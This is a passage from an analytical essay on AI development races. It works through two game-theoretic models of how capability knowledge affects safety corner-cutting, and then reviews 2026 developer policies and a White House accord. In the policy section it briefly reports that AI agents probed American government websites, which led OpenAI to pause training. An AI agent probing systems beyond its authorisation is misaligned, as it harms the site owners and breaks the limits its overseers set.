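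Developers can't yet rule out either a lasting winner or a lead that keeps changing hands, and which one they expect affects what they would agree to. The two powers in Forethought's scenario gain a great deal from sharing because the loser would otherwise be left with almost nothing. Companies that expect to keep overtaking one another have much less to insure against.

### What a race looks like when everyone knows the score

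Knowing its rank affects more than which rule a developer wants. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that are racing to build the first very powerful AI and can each move faster by taking fewer precautions.

Every team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *x* − *s* finishes first, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

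With two teams, the equilibrium level of safety depends on what they know. It never exceeds 1.

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose *s* = µ / 2*e*.
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *x* / (1 + *e*).
- If both know everything, the leader chooses *s* = Δ / *e*, where Δ is its lead in capability.

The last result follows from what the second team could gain by taking more risk. To finish first, it must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ. It will do so if winning that way is worth more than the (1 − *e*)*s* it can expect if the leader wins. The leader therefore has to keep its own safety low enough that the second team gains nothing by overtaking it. When *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the highest safety level the leader can choose is 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1, it can take every precaution and still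 win.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to four cases.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (µ) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, a team that knows nothing can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55% by cutting its safety from 1 to 0.9. But its AI would then fail one time in ten, so its expected payoff would drop slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. Weak teams have a reason to cut safety once they know their own capability, and if teams know everyone's capability, a strong team with a close rival has to cut safety too.

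Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it is always safest for teams to know nobody's capability, including their own. When teams do have information, knowing everybody's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only their own, as in the third row. In 2013 they thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that can compare released models every few weeks are now far from complete ignorance.

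### Close rivals and distant ones

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. They consider two states racing for a dangerous military technology, and replace certain victory with a probability:

Pr(*i* wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*kᵢ* − *kⱼ*)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 in *k* has a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88% chance when *m* is 20.

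When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has room to be careful. If they are close, both reduce safety to gain a small advantage. The table gives the risk of disaster, newly calculated from the model, when both capabilities are public and enmity is 0.9. When the states are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2 divided by the product of decisiveness and enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

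| Decisiveness (*m*) | Level | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| 5 | 56% | 55% | 22% |
| 20 | 89% | 86% | 24% |

At moderate and high decisiveness, a wide gap makes the race much safer. When luck matters most, as in the first row, close rivals have no reason to cut corners, and the only risk is that a developer far behind will gamble.

Whether states should know each other's capabilities then depends on how decisive the race is (*m*). In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. When *m* is about 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge.

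They illustrate the two effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States believed it was far behind in long-range missiles and hurried to build them. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so better information might have prevented the rush. Learning more had the opposite effect in 1957, when the Americans saw from Sputnik that the Soviet satellite programme was further along than they had thought and gave their own delayed programme priority. These examples make the mechanism plausible but don't test the model, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

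AI companies overtake one another so often that a small lead now seems to give little assurance of being first later, which suggests low decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues make a similar point in a summary of their paper for the Effective Altruism Forum. They observe that AI laboratories publish results about their capabilities and still invest in safety, contrary to the earlier model's prediction, and they attribute this to uncertainty about how research will turn out. They also warn against relying heavily on any one model, including their own.

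A lead can become more decisive over time, however. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published their findings on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States was spending heavily and racing to finish. If AI developers come to believe that one more step will decide the contest, knowing that they are level could become much more dangerous than it is now.

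Both models show one way an agreement could help, although neither includes one. A rule that guarantees the loser part of the gains lowers enmity, because a team then loses less when a rival wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving the enmity between two fully informed teams cuts the risk from 42% to 23%, as the first two rows of the earlier table show. Such a rule would be useful even after everyone knew who was ahead, provided the leader could be trusted to keep it.

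Emery-Xu and colleagues favour openness about capabilities at an early and uncertain stage, so that developers who are behind don't take risks out of mistaken fear. But openness also lets developers work out which cooperation rule to prefer, and Torges's argument depends on their not knowing. Developers could avoid this conflict by agreeing on the rule first and disclosing their capabilities afterwards.

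### What developers did in 2026

In the race models, a developer takes more care when it has a clear lead. A policy change at Anthropic follows the same logic. Until February 2026, the company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped the promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

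Anthropic didn't have such a lead at the time. On 5 February, it released Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 155.0 on Epoch's index, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 156.2. But the two companies had been just as close in 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic's promise to pause was still in force, so closeness alone can't explain the timing of its withdrawal. A company can also withdraw such a promise without taking less care in its daily work.

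In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. The call is consistent with Anthropic's position in February, because a company unwilling to fall behind by pausing alone may gladly slow down if its rivals do too.

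Other developers' responses varied. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, he pointed out that Meta had already held back a model.

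Meta's dissent is hardly evidence that a company's position explains its answer. A slowdown preserves the existing order, so the two leading companies should favour it and a company six months behind should oppose it. Meta's answer fits this pattern, but xAI was about as far behind and its owner took the other side. Even if one of the four companies had dissented at random, there would have been an even chance that it was one of the two trailing companies.

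The companies also differed in how much they committed to. Musk's post committed xAI to nothing, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI would have to let outsiders into their offices. OpenAI had other reasons to want a slower pace. The same month, it paused training of its latest models, and the Associated Press linked the decision to incidents in which its agents had probed American government websites. One might have expected a company in a close race to continue training despite the incidents.

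On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit describes as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Companies in very different positions could accept it, much as states with and without mining technology accepted the common heritage principle in 1970. A company's position may matter more when the terms are binding. To test this, a researcher would need to follow the same companies for several years and see whether they change their stance when they gain or lose the lead, while allowing for accidents, new laws and changes of management.
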